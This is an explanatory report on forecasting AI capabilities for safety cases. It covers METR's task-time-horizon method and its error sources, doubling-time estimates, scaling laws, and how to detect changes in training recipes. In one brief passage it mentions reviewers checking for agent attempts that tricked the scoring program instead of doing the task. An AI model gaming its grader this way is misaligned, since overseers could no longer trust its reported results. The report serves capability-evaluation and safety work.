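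The study used two cybersecurity benchmarks, with 117 challenges in total. It could test its hacking predictions only on the last two half-years, because too few earlier models had been run on such tasks. A mean squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about half a unit. With a slope of 1, that changes a 50% chance of success to about 62%, which would be enough to put the developer's next model over its threshold. Both half-years also came after reasoning models arrived, so nobody has seen how accurate the method's hacking estimates would be through a change of that size.

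## Measuring and extrapolating the length of tasks that AI agents complete

As models improve, forecasters have to keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid this by measuring tasks in working time, which has no upper limit. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent succeeds at in half of its attempts. The length is the time a skilled person would take. The agent is usually several times faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for 12 hours.

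A safety team may find task length in hours easier to use than a benchmark score. The team can ask an expert how long a certain kind of break-in would take, but it is much harder to say what score on a hacking benchmark the same break-in would require.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first times people on the tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4,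 the geometric mean is 2 hours (√(1 × 4)), compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate.

METR then connects an AI model to software that gives it tools, adjusts the setup on separate tasks, and runs the resulting agent on each task in the suite about six to eight times. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for attempts in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

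The next step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR gives the equation as:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *h* is its 50% horizon, the task length at which the bracket is zero and the chance is one half. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, the agent has a 40% chance on a task twice as long as its horizon. Each model has its own *h* and β. METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty versions of one problem don't dominate the fit.

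Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

### Success rates other than 50%

Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

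| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 20% | 121 hours |
| 5% | About 1,620 hours |

The high success rates at the top of this table are relevant to someone who wants to hand work over to an agent. A developer making an inability argument needs the low rates at the bottom and has to name a task length beyond which the model almost never succeeds, because an attack that succeeds one time in five is still dangerous. But no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and at that length the model's chance of success on this curve is still 37%, so every figure below 37% is an extrapolation.

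The low end of the curve isn't estimated separately, because a curve with only two constants has to be symmetrical. The 20% horizon is therefore as many times longer than 12 hours as the 80% horizon is shorter (about ten times in each case). If the model fails more of the one-hour tasks, the curve becomes shallower and the 20% horizon tends to rise, although those failures are hardly evidence that the model can do 121-hour tasks. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors acknowledged the reverse problem in notes for METR, which is that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

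The same notes say that fitting a 99% horizon would require a much larger and better suite, with about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length and errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Similar numbers apply when a model fails every task. A model that fails 300 independent tasks of a given length could still have a true success rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would fail all 300 about one time in twenty. METR (2026) reports that Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier version. A model that failed all 31 could still have a true success rate of about 9%, or higher if the tasks resemble one another.

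A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. On its results page, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after failures would help an attacker only on the mixed third, but the attacker could rely on the agent for the tasks it always completes.

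### Errors in a single measurement

Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central figure of 12 hours literally. The upper end is the one that matters for safety, and it is more than five times the central figure.

METR's March analysis estimates how much each source of error could change the 50% horizons of recent models:

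| Source of error | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Noise in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, and generally within 5–10% for other models |

The published confidence intervals cover only the first. METR estimated it by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each sample.

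The curve's shape matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The fitting method penalizes a failure ten times as much when the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success as when it predicted 50%. Failures on easy tasks therefore make the whole curve shallower, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

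METR tried eleven other ways to fit the curve and compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. The most accurate version gave every model the same slope. It implies a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, and a 20% horizon of about 44 hours instead of 121. A reasonable change in the statistical method can therefore change a developer's estimate of the 20% horizon by nearly a factor of three. Both 20% estimates are still longer than the longest task.

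The third row of the table concerns the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since some are that long only because a person was slow or a guess was too high. To estimate the effect on the horizons, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number, because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

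About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by almost five hours, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few public machine-learning tasks, on which its success rate was 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks for memorised answers found nothing. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this type of task.

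Using only the private tasks and applying the noise correction gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of the confidence interval. METR also found a mistake in its fitting software that month, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Most of these corrections make models look less capable, which might reassure a safety team, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found one that makes them look more capable. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that, and counting such attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The January notes say the omission is justified because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but also that counting failures would make the measured tasks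 longer. ErnestScribbler also found that if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

### The ceiling of the suite

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite.

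A developer whose model reaches that level knows roughly the lower bound of its horizon but has little idea of the upper bound, where an error is dangerous. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. A statistician who works with METR has said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had recorded human completion times, and that researchers had estimated the rest.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially,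 but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A developer could not safely infer from a model's poor judgment about research that it would also be poor at hacking. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A break-in is similarly easy to check, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't.

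### Different horizons for different work

A model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for computer work that relies on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. The METR notes attribute this partly to poor perception. They also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. On one set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it. The reason is unclear, according to the notes. The method fails for any kind of work in which length doesn't predict difficulty.

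Even within software, time horizons are shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. He compares these figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about 3.

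Naam also argues that the real horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. OpenAI's own figures seem at first to conflict with this. *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The two accounts are compatible because growth depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's curve has two constants, so OpenAI's two groups of tasks are just enough to fit it for each month, if every task is placed at the (geometric) middle of its group:

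| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 5.3 times |

This calculation is crude because the 80% row and the October figure in the 20% row lie outside the range of the data, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed the kind of work they give to agents. But it shows how an agent can remain unreliable on short tasks while getting much better at long ones. Someone who followed only the 80% horizon would conclude that little had changed in seven months. A safety team should be more interested in the bottom row, which grew fastest.

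### How fast the horizon doubles

Published doubling times range from about seven months to under four, mainly because forecasters include different models. METR's original estimate of about seven months used models from 2019 to early 2025. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, divided the data by year and found faster growth in the later years. *METR Time Horizons*, which used the January 2026 update, gives roughly tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024. An independent reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used only the models in Time Horizon 1.1 and found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

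| Estimate | Data window | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* | Models in Time Horizon 1.1 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
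| *METR Time Horizons* | The recent trend, as of January 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A 12-hour horizon today would grow to 39 hours in a year at the slowest of these rates and 120 hours at the fastest. The interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months doesn't cover the spread between these rates, because it describes the uncertainty within one set of models.

The recent growth rate reflects current training methods, which is a reason to extrapolate from it, but *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the compute budget and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. The recent acceleration may also not be entirely real. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. He argues that the confidence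 interval, from 5 to 66 hours, is too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months is real.

### Why the long-run slope is sturdier

According to the METR notes, the long-run slope is the most important result, and the exact horizon of any one model matters much less. GPT-2, the earliest model in the series, could have a horizon of half a second or three seconds without changing the trend much. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold error is comparatively small. If every horizon were too high by the same factor, the line would be too high but its slope would be correct.

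An error in the latest model's horizon changes the estimated doubling time more when the period is short. If GPT-2 had a horizon of 3 seconds in February 2019 and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled 13.8 times in 84 months, or once every 6.1 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is only 6 hours, the doubling time becomes 6.6 months, which is 8% longer. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Measured from o1, the doubling time is 3.4 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours and 4.4 months if it is 6, a difference of more than 30%.

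ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion about errors in the human times. Across every variation of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, even though the horizons changed a good deal. These checks can't rule out an error that grows with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than the people given the easier tasks would have. The long tasks would then look too short, the newest models' measured horizons would be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data. The notes also report a related worry from one of METR's researchers. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

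A robust long-run slope is also of limited use in forecasting the next model, because seven years of data can give a precise estimate of the average rate without showing whether that rate still applies.

### Four curves through the same data

The trend line assumes exponential growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaces METR's two separate steps with a single statistical model that covers the AI models, the tasks and the trend, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to a constant doubling time, a quadratic curve makes the doublings come ever faster, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve eventually levels off.

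All four fitted the existing results about equally well. They made very different predictions about when the 50% horizon would reach one month of human work, or 125 years, a level used in some forecasts of fully automated programming:

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
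| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same ambiguity in loss curves. For task length, the three growing curves reach one month of work within about ten months of each other, but they reach 125 years of work two and a half years apart. A developer who needs a forecast for the next six months can therefore tolerate uncertainty about the curve's shape much better than someone predicting the end of the decade.

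A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit those earlier years badly. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models, and the four fits were still close. None of the smooth curves fitted well around a bend in the data shortly before the reasoning models. METR reports on its results page that exponential growth fitted the original data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because the data show no slowdown and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

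### The dispute over 80% horizons

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, which led to a more technical argument with METR. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty, 99% for an easy one and 20% for a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, it will complete about 66% of one-hour tasks. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it, so the model averages 80% only on shorter tasks.

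The author calls the two versions of the horizon "typical" and "marginal", and had assumed that METR reported the typical one. METR's researchers answered that their method is closer to the marginal version. They fit the curve to all attempts on all tasks, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. The author accepted that METR's figure wasn't the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one.

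For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, the reanalysis estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the reanalysis treated guessed task lengths as if they were measured, so that errors in the guesses looked like differences in difficulty. The reanalysis's author found this plausible, but also thought that with so little data on human times, anyone's estimate of the 80% horizon would depend mostly on prior assumptions.

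Variation in task difficulty matters as much at low success rates as it does for reliability, but it lengthens the time horizon instead of shortening it. In the reanalysis's model, the marginal 80% horizon is about 22 times shorter than the typical one. The model is roughly symmetrical, so its marginal 20% horizon should be about 22 times longer than the typical one, because some very long tasks are easy for the AI. An attacker can look for those tasks instead of choosing targets at random.

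## Checking whether the training recipe has changed

Scaling laws and task-horizon trends describe models that developers have already trained. To extend either to the next model, a forecaster has to make assumptions about the training recipe, meaning the data, model design, training settings, post-training and tools. If the recipe changes enough to break the fitted relationship (a regime change), the method's past errors may no longer be much help in estimating its next error.

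### What a compute law holds fixed

An equation from Ho and colleagues makes the assumption visible. It relates a model's general capability *C<sub>m</sub>* to its training compute *F*:

*C<sub>m</sub>* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. If a developer trains a family of models with one recipe, *b* stays the same, and a line fitted to the small models can predict the capability of the large ones. Ho and colleagues estimate *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. They also estimate that *b* rose by about 0.3 units a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year (*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>). This figure is rough, since their estimates for the three families range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

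A forecast from compute goes wrong as soon as *b* changes. The slope of a trend over time already includes the usual improvement in recipes, so a forecast from that trend goes wrong only when recipes start to improve faster or slower than before.

### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, these laws implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Their own results, published two years later, implied increasing both about 3.2 times. In between, developers trained large models on little text for their size. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own model,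 Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per parameter.

The refitted Chinchilla constants imply that a developer could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its compute by training a smaller model on more text. At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, following Kaplan's advice would have wasted about six-sevenths of the compute. Anyone who treated Kaplan's 2020 law as the limit of what compute could achieve would therefore have underestimated later models.

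Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during training. Two years later, in 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and, as Lourie and colleagues recount, traced the difference instead to how each team counted parameters, how long it took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether it tuned its settings separately for each model size. The old law had no variable for how well a model was tuned.

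Lourie and colleagues' experiments suggest that tuning matters most. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. By contrast, all six ways of counting parameters gave reasonable laws. Small models are the hardest to tune. About 8% of random settings came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Careless tuning can therefore make the small models in a ladder look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of size.

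### Small models trained on more text

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now often train them on far more text than the ratio implies, which is called over-training. According to the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, nearly 250 per parameter. Under the refit's constants, its loss should be about the same as that of a model trained with 20 tokens per parameter and a little over half the compute. A law based on compute alone would therefore overestimate the model's capability, which is less dangerous in a safety forecast than underestimating it.

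The missing variable is the number of tokens per parameter, *M*. Gadre and colleagues added it to the law:

*L* = *E* + (*aM*<sup>η</sup> + *bM*<sup>−η</sup>)*C*<sup>−η</sup>

Here *C* is training compute, and *E*, *a*, *b* and η are constants to fit (this *b* is not Ho and colleagues' recipe term). Changing *M* shifts the curve of loss against compute without changing its exponent. The law was fitted to four small models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one 11-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter. It could then predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 640 tokens per parameter, which took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together.

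The scaling law was easy to extend to this new regime because the researchers could vary *M* with little compute. They needed only one tiny over-trained model to fit the effect of over-training. A forecaster can't run a similar test on a training method that nobody has invented yet.

### Better results without new pretraining

A scaling law for pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from post-training or tools. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements such as better prompts, tool use and fine-tuning, and expressed each as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold one, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

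Ho and colleagues' estimate of *k* implies that a fivefold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of about 0.27 units of capability. That gain would raise a score from 50% to about 69% on a hacking benchmark with a slope of 3. An old model given new tools could therefore cross the developer's 60% threshold. The missing variable is the effort put into post-training and elicitation, which is much harder to measure than tokens per parameter.

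### Reasoning before answering

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This added two variables. One was the compute used for reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of training. The other was run-time compute, the computation a finished model uses each time it works on a problem. Older scaling laws left out run-time compute.

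xAI's Grok models show how much this can matter. Epoch AI assumes that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3 and used somewhere between 1.1 and 1.8 times as much compute in total. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 147, compared with 139 for Grok 3. Even 1.8 times the compute should have added only about 2 points by Ho and colleagues' value of *k*.

GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably used less training compute. The gap is 0.56 units on Ho and colleagues' original scale. Closing it with GPT-4.5's recipe would have taken roughly 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, with a range of 16 to 106 times depending on which LLaMA family is used to set *k*.

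This also weakens rules based on training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and Grok 4 used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The revoked US reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have covered Grok 4 but probably not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored slightly higher.

### The acceleration of 2024

To test whether progress on its index had sped up, Epoch fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new best score between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fitted best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an increase Epoch rounds to 90%. The bent line fitted better than a single straight one, even after a penalty for its extra constants. When Epoch resampled the data, the bent line still fitted better in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending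 on the penalty. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1.

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but the date doesn't quite fit. The 90% interval for the bend ends in August 2024, before o1-preview came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, found much the same in METR's task horizons. Its author repeatedly removed a fifth of the models and refitted the line. The median date for the bend was late April 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster part of the line. (Epoch's own fit to METR's horizons put the bend in October.)

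The early date may come partly from Epoch's method, which required the two lines to meet and so couldn't represent a sudden jump. Suppose the best score had risen by 8 points a year, jumped 5 points in September 2024, and then risen by 15 points a year. Extended backward, the later line would meet the earlier one about eight and a half months before the jump (5/7 of a year), and a fitted bend would probably fall between that point and the jump.

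Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier AI models and predicting later ones. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

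Reasoning models therefore probably explain most of the acceleration, but it is hard to tell which part of the new recipe was responsible. As Epoch notes, developers increased reinforcement learning, run-time compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months. A commenter on the forum post suggested that some developers had used reinforcement learning on software tasks earlier, in models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would account for the early bend. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they tested unrelated kinds of work.

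### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Some researchers have started to do for reinforcement learning what Gadre and colleagues did for over-training. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours). They fitted this S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

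*R* is the success rate on held-out problems, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the rate before reinforcement learning, and *A* is the ceiling. *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* is the steepness of the curve. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 40%, with a ceiling of 70%, a *C*<sub>mid</sub> of 10,000 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1, would reach 65% after 50,000 GPU-hours. Doubling the compute would add only 2.3 points.

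Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted a run's success rate at 100,000 GPU-hours from the early part of the run. However, the forecast covered only one run, on problems like those the model was trained on. They also found that different recipes have different ceilings on success rate, though some changes, such as how the training averages its errors, mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. A developer can use a scaling law like this to decide how long to continue a run, but needs to fit a new one when the recipe changes.

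### Warnings before a large run

The developer is the first to know that its recipe has changed, and it can try the new recipe on small models before the large run. Lourie and colleagues tested this approach on where to place the layers that keep a network's internal values in a stable range, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They fitted curves to results from models with 4 and 34 million parameters, checked the curves at 134 million, and reached the accepted answer using the compute of a handful of billion-parameter runs.

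However, their extrapolations depended on an assumption about the floor of the loss curve. The curves eventually crossed and the rejected design won if the two designs had separate floors, but the accepted design stayed ahead if they shared one. Small trials are therefore better for detecting that a recipe has changed the curve than for predicting how strong a much larger model will be. They also help little if the developer changes its data, which new post-training usually involves, because models with equal loss may then differ in capabilities.

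Outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose. In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, the company's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that training compute hadn't started to grow faster. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with much uncertainty.

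If METR is right, the missing variable this time is the amount of research that AI does, which affects how quickly every other part of the recipe improves. METR (2026) had already criticised the research section of Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate progress in this way. The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

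The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That is a serious objection to full disclosure, but a forecaster doesn't need the details of a new method to know that an old curve is suspect. A developer could say that it had changed its post-training, or that its total compute figures were no longer comparable with earlier ones, without revealing its methods.

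### Warnings from finished models

Without disclosure, a forecaster has to wait for new models and look at their residuals, the differences between their scores and the forecasts. The table extends the old rate of 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.3 in April 2024:

| Model | Release | Forecast | Score on Epoch's index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.0 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
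| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 128.3 | 132.3 (125.2–134.0) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 130.8 | 135.2 (129.7–139.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 133.0 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |

All four models beat the forecast, but only o1's interval excludes it. The first convincing warning therefore came three months after the first reasoning model. (This is generous to the method, since the scores and the old rate both come from an analysis that Epoch did much later.)

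A single score is a weak basis for declaring a break, although a forecaster who treated every large residual as a break could react sooner. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Claude Mythos Preview, converts that model's jump on the index into 2.86 doublings of its task horizon and gets a horizon of 87 hours, but METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, another leading model, is nearly 7 points wide, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate.

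It is safer to wait for several misses in the same direction. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, five models in a row will beat it only about 3% of the time. But Epoch's 17 record-setting models came out at a rate of about one every three months, so waiting for five could take more than a year.

Released models are also late evidence. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone with only the public scores could have seen a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

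A breakpoint test automatically searches for a bend. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to simulated data and raised an alarm whenever the second was at least twice as steep as the first. With moderate noise, the test caught a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. If there is a one-in-five chance that progress has really sped up, and the test catches every real speed-up, an alarm will be right only about 40% of the time. On the real data, the estimated rate of progress after the 2024 speed-up was 1.95 times the earlier rate, so the test would not have raised an alarm. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single bend they simulated.

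In practice, warnings have taken much longer than two or three months. In March 2025, METR's paper on task horizons suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that the suggestion rested on six data points. The paper came out 11 months after the bend in Epoch's index. A developer who waited for that warning and then spent nine months building safeguards would have been ready 20 months after the bend. By then, the best models would have been about 12 index points above the old trend, half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

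### Why nobody can date the next break

Some scaling laws have breaks built in. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed what they called broken neural scaling laws, in which a curve can change slope one or more times. With a single break, the equation is:

*L* = *a* + *bC*<sup>−*c*<sub>0</sub></sup>(1 + (*C*/*d*)<sup>1/*f*</sup>)<sup>−*c*<sub>1</sub>*f*</sup>

The break is at compute *d*, and *f* sets how gradual it is. The part of the loss above the floor *a* shrinks with exponent *c*<sub>0</sub> far below *d* and *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> far above it. This formula can fit a bend very well once there are models on both sides of the bend.

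Data from before the break contain almost no trace of it. With *f* = 0.25 and *c*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, the last factor in the equation is 0.9999975 at a tenth of the break's compute, so the break changes the loss by less than 0.0003%. That is far smaller than the error in even the Delphi team's very accurate forecast, which missed by up to 0.2%. At ten times the break's compute, the factor is 0.79, so the break reduces the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth. A forecaster with only the earlier models could place the break at almost any later point, or leave it out, and fit the data equally well.

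A new recipe is even harder to anticipate, because its arrival isn't tied to a particular amount of compute. Reasoning models appeared when OpenAI made the method work and released the result, a date that forecasters could not have predicted by extrapolating earlier models' scores.

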